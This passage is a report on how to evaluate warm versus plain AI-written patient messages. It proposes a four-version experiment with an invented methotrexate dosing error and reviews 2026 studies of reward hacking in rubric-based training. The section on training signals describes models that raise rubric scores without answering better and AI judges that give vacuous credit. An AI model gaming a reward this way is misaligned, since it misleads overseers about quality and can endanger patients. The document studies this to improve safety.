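A hospital comparing only two sources, such as physicians and a chatbot, also has difficulty separating the effect of length from the effect of the source. The formula needs plenty of cases in which the physician wrote as much as the chatbot, but in the forum study by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot's replies were about four times as long as the physicians'. Without enough of these cases, the adjusted result is mostly a guess about replies that nobody wrote. The method is therefore most useful as a warning. If a large lead disappears after adjustment, evaluators should find out how the extra style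 affects patients before they reward it.

### An experiment with four versions of each text

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by changing the wording themselves. The experiment that would best isolate the effect of wording uses four versions of each text, with or without warm wording and with or without a planted error. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with medical messages for patients.

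In the invented example below, a patient is starting methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. People take it once a week for this condition, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal.

| | Correct | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Take your methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week. Call the clinic if you get a fever. | Take your methotrexate once a day, at the same time each day. Call the clinic if you get a fever. |
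| Warm | Starting a new medicine can feel daunting, and it's fine to have questions. Take your methotrexate once a week, on the same day each week. Call the clinic if you get a fever. | Starting a new medicine can feel daunting, and it's fine to have questions. Take your methotrexate once a day, at the same time each day. Call the clinic if you get a fever. |

Before the study, clinicians would confirm that the plain and warm versions contain the same facts and that the error is serious. Each patient would then read one randomly chosen version and rate how caring it seems and how much they would trust its advice. The table shows two possible sets of trust ratings, both invented.

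| | Correct text | Text with error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Warm wording, first possibility | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Warm wording, second possibility | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Here, warm wording raises trust by 0.4 points between the two texts with correct advice. Comparing the empathy ratings of the same two texts would show whether wording alone can make a medical text seem more caring.

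The gap between the correct and incorrect plain texts shows how well patients notice the error without the influence of tone. If this gap is close to zero, the error is too hard for patients to detect, and the experiment cannot show whether warmth hides it.

The most important comparison is between the two gaps. In the first possibility, warmth makes patients more accepting of both texts but no worse at telling them apart. In the second, the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, which would be direct evidence that warmth makes the error harder to notice. If patients gave yes-or-no answers about whether to follow the advice, researchers could also use signal detection to separate these two effects.

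Clinicians who don't know about the planted errors should also rate all four versions for accuracy. The warm and plain correct versions state the same facts, so if these clinicians rated the warm one as more accurate, its tone would be raising their accuracy scores through a halo effect.

The design needs a third wording that matches the warm text's length with neutral words, such as a sentence about the clinic's opening hours. Separate groups of patients should rate empathy and trust. The researchers would also need dozens of messages with different kinds of error. They could prepare these as Farrow and colleagues did, using two AI models to decide which errors fitted each reply, a program to check that nothing else had changed, and clinicians to review a sample.

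The study would also have to be large, because the difference between two gaps is less certain than either gap alone. Measuring it equally well takes twice as many people per version. If 100 patients read each version of one message and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about ±0.28 for each gap and ±0.39 for the difference between them. A study of that size could detect the fall of 0.6 in the example but could easily miss a fall of 0.3. Finally, the participants should judge fictional cases, and the researchers should tell them about the errors as soon as they finish.

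### When ratings become a training signal

Developers use scores to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, people or another model score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it helps patients. If a sympathetic opening raises the score as much as correcting a wrong dose, training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

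In Arena's 2025 results, very positive replies usually beat neutral ones, so a model trained on ordinary preference votes would probably become more cheerful. But the results are observational, and the positive replies may also have been better in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate, although they did not use ratings for the training.

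The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns training on medical rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model's replies to 718 HealthBench questions before and after such training. "Reward hacking" means gaining a higher score without doing the task better. The trained model's reply scored higher on the rubric for 487 questions, but AI judges who did not have the rubric preferred it on only 311. On 237 questions, the trained model's reply scored higher on the rubric but the judges preferred the original. The judges also rated the trained model's replies as more complete, at 5.44 out of 7 compared with 4.60. Criteria for verified correctness made up only 7.8% of the rubrics' weight, so adding material could raise the score far more than removing a mistake.

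*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) left some of HealthBench's criteria out of training. Clinicians had written these criteria to test whether a reply gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in the text. Training on the sum of the other criteria raised the scores for those criteria, but the score on the omitted criteria fell below that of the untrained model. An AI judge did the scoring, so clinicians might find a smaller or larger decline. The paper proposes giving credit only when a reply meets criteria jointly, so that points for extra detail can't make up for a wrong decision.

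An AI judge can score replies wrongly even when the rubric is sound. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which AI judges give high marks for a criterion although the reply doesn't contain the required information. A model trained with such a judge could earn points for mentioning that the dose matters without stating the dose.

Exam scores can also fall as rubric scores rise. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Naver, cites a project in which rubric-based training raised a model's score on a hard version of HealthBench from 9.5 to 33.2, while its score on MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice medical test, fell from 22.4 to 17.6. Naver instead trained separate versions of its own model on exam questions, diagnoses and conversations, each with its own kind of score, and then combined them. The combined model's score on the hard version of HealthBench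 rose from 23.0 to 41.9 without losing accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

Most of these studies are about models that learned to cover more points, and none isolates the effect of warmth, but they still support two precautions when training a model on empathy ratings. Developers should design the reward so that any reply with a serious error fails, however good its tone. They should also keep some accuracy tests, and the clinicians who score them, out of the training, because a high score on a test the model was trained to pass is weaker evidence that patients will be safe.

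### Measuring what patients understand and do

Even a carefully adjusted rating records an opinion about a text. To find out whether a message works, researchers also have to ask what patients understood, remembered and did.

Comprehension is the easiest of these to test. An evaluator could ask a patient who has read the methotrexate message, "How many days next week will you take it?" *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* recommends that clinicians ask patients to restate the next step in their own words, which also reveals misunderstandings that a fixed question would miss. Testing recall means asking again later, perhaps after a week, without letting the patient reread the message.

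These answers need to be marked against correct medical advice as well as the text. A patient who read the faulty version and remembers "once a day" has understood and recalled it perfectly but is in danger. That patient would get full marks if the evaluation counted only recall.

In tests of action, patients say what they would do next. In the study by Huang and colleagues, caregivers often complained that answers left out when to seek help, which symptoms to watch for or how long to wait. Researchers could describe a child whose fever has lasted four days, let caregivers use a chatbot's answer and record whether they would stay at home, call a doctor or go to hospital. The test should include both children who need urgent care and those who don't, because otherwise a message that frightened everyone into going to hospital would get a perfect score.

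People may not do what they say they would do, so the most convincing evidence would come from real messages. A hospital could randomly send patients plain or warm versions of the same checked advice, then compare how many in each group take the right dose, attend a follow-up test or write back because they are confused. Because both versions would have to be safe, this kind of trial can measure the benefits of warmth but not whether warmth hides errors.

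Such trials can need thousands of patients. If 5% of people misuse a medicine after a plain message and 4% after a warm one, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller studies could use more common outcomes, such as whether patients can state their dose correctly the next day.

*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* also suggests measuring whether patients recognise wrong advice, understand the AI's role, feel respected and can reach a clinician. It recommends comparing these results between groups of patients, since a service with good average results may still fail people who read poorly or speak another language. It defines success as patients becoming better at telling reliable advice from unreliable advice, and advises against aiming for the highest possible trust. The paper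 reports no trial of these proposals.
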